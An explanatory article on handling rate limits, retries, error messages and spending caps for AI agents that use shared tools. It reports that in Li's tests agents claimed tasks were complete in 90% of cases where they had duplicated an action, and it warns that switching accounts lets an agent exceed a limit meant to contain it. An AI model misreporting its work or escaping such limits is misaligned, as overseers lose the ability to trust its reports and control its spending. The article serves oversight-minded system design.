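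A circuit breaker temporarily stops all requests. When at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, HiveMind's breaker refuses all requests for ten seconds, then lets one through as a test. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, the wait starts again. The breaker should count only failures that suggest overload, or one agent's badly written queries could cut off every other agent. According to a summary by Nextpoint, a software company, an Amazon article favours retry budgets over circuit breakers, partly because breakers are hard to test.

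### Which program should retry?

AWS recommends that lower layers retry once or not at all and leave any further retries to a higher layer. When the caller is an agent, the highest layer is the model, and using it to handle a short delay is expensive. At $3 per million tokens, sending a 50,000-token record back to the model costs $0.15, and the model then generates the same call again. The program around the model can repeat the call without paying for any tokens.

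Experiments with such automatic retries seem to conflict. Agyemang and colleagues put a program between simulated agents and a simulated model provider, and found that retrying failed calls was the program's most important feature. When it limited simultaneous calls but didn't retry failed ones, 82% of agents still failed, although a single unrecovered error was enough to make an agent fail. Li found that hidden retries of tool calls lowered from 72% to 50% the share of cases in which every action happened exactly once.

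Retrying a model call costs money but normally changes nothing else, whereas retrying a payment can pay someone twice. The program around the agent should retry reads, requests that the service refused before starting, and actions with an idempotency key. It should pass other failures to the agent, marked as having an unknown outcome. All retries should count towards the run's budget and deadline, and the software layers below this program should not add retries of their own.

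How long to wait depends on the error. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of rules for programs that run agents, recommends waiting out a rate limit of up to a minute, but switching or stopping if the wait is longer. It recommends never retrying when credit has run out. When a subscription plan is used up, it recommends moving the agent to the user's next account. This keeps work going, but an operator who set the limit to contain the agent should disable account switching, because a second account gives the agent a second allowance.

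### What to tell the agent

A refusal should state which limit the agent reached, when it resets, whether a smaller request would pass and what to do next. For the shop's agent, that could look like this:

| Limit reached | When it resets | Would a smaller request pass? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 requests a minute | In 20 seconds | No | Wait 20 seconds, then call `run_query` again |
| 10 gigabytes per query | Never | Yes | Add a date filter and call `run_query` again |
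| 60 seconds per query | Never | Probably | Narrow the query; do not repeat it unchanged |
| $10 for the run | Never | No | Report what is done and what is missing, then stop |

The error message should state whether the action had started. A request that the service rejected before acting on it is safe to send again, but one that timed out may already have taken effect.

The next step matters more than one might expect. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, gave five OpenAI models tasks in which one tool call hit a rate limit. The agents had no clock, and the same call would have worked if they had simply repeated it. The share of tasks they recovered depended almost entirely on the message:

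| Message | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

Most agents gave up when told only that they had reached a rate limit. Giving up is the safer mistake for a shared system, but it wastes a run when the agent needed to wait only a few seconds. The vaguest message led to far more retries than the accurate one, so hiding the reason for a refusal may encourage the behaviour the limit is meant to prevent. In a survey of 150 widely used tool servers, Xu and Wu found 30 rate-limit messages that included a next step. Twenty were instructions to wait and retry, and none included the call to repeat.

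*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, asks for a fixed error code and, where possible, a waiting time. Its example message is only "Rate limit exceeded", which is close to the wording that made most agents in Xu and Wu's test give up.

Xu and Wu did not make agents actually wait, so their results do not show whether agents would wait long enough. Neither they nor Li tested how agents react to a spent budget. The program around the agent should therefore do the waiting, and the limit should stay in force no matter what the agent does next.

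### End the run, pause it or raise the limit?

When a run has used up its budget, an operator can end it, pause it for a person's decision, or let the system raise the limit. Suppose a run has spent its $10. If the task is legitimate, it needs another $3. If the agent is in a loop, more money won't help. Reviewing a paused run takes a person five minutes, which costs $5. Leaving aside the $3 that a legitimate task needs anyway, the extra costs are:

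| Response | Legitimate task | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | Up to $10 to repeat the work, less with a checkpoint | Nothing |
| Pause for a person | $5 and a delay, perhaps overnight | $5 |
| Raise the limit once, by $3 | Nothing | $3 |
| Raise the limit whenever the run reaches it | Nothing | No upper limit |

The last option turns a hard cap into an alert. A single small increase can be reasonable, though. If p is the share of runs at the limit that are loops, x the size of the increase and h the cost of a review, asking a person is cheaper when

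p × x > h.

If 70% of such runs are loops, a $5 review pays for itself when the increase is more than about $7. If only 20% are, the increase has to exceed $25. This assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly and that the delay does no harm, so urgent work justifies a somewhat larger automatic increase.

An operator can also slow a run before it reaches its limit. AWS recommends slowing heavy but normal use as a budget runs low, and stopping runaway sessions. Slowing a run gives a person more time to look at it if it seems doubtful. It suits rate and money limits better than limits on connections or locks, because a slower run may hold those for longer.

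There is little evidence on how well pausing to ask a person works. In Li's tests, agents could ask a simulated operator, who answered correctly after 15 simulated minutes. When the strongest models could not check whether an action had happened, they asked in 87% of cases and caused fewer duplicates (13%) than when they could check (around 30%). But they were asking about uncertain outcomes, not budgets, and a real operator may be asleep or give a wrong answer.

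A paused run should save its state, end any open transaction and release its connections, or it will block other users while it waits. It also needs a default action in case nobody responds. If the agent has used up its budget, the default should be to end the run. Anyone who responds should see the latest tool calls and their results, not just the agent's summary. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases in which they had duplicated an action.
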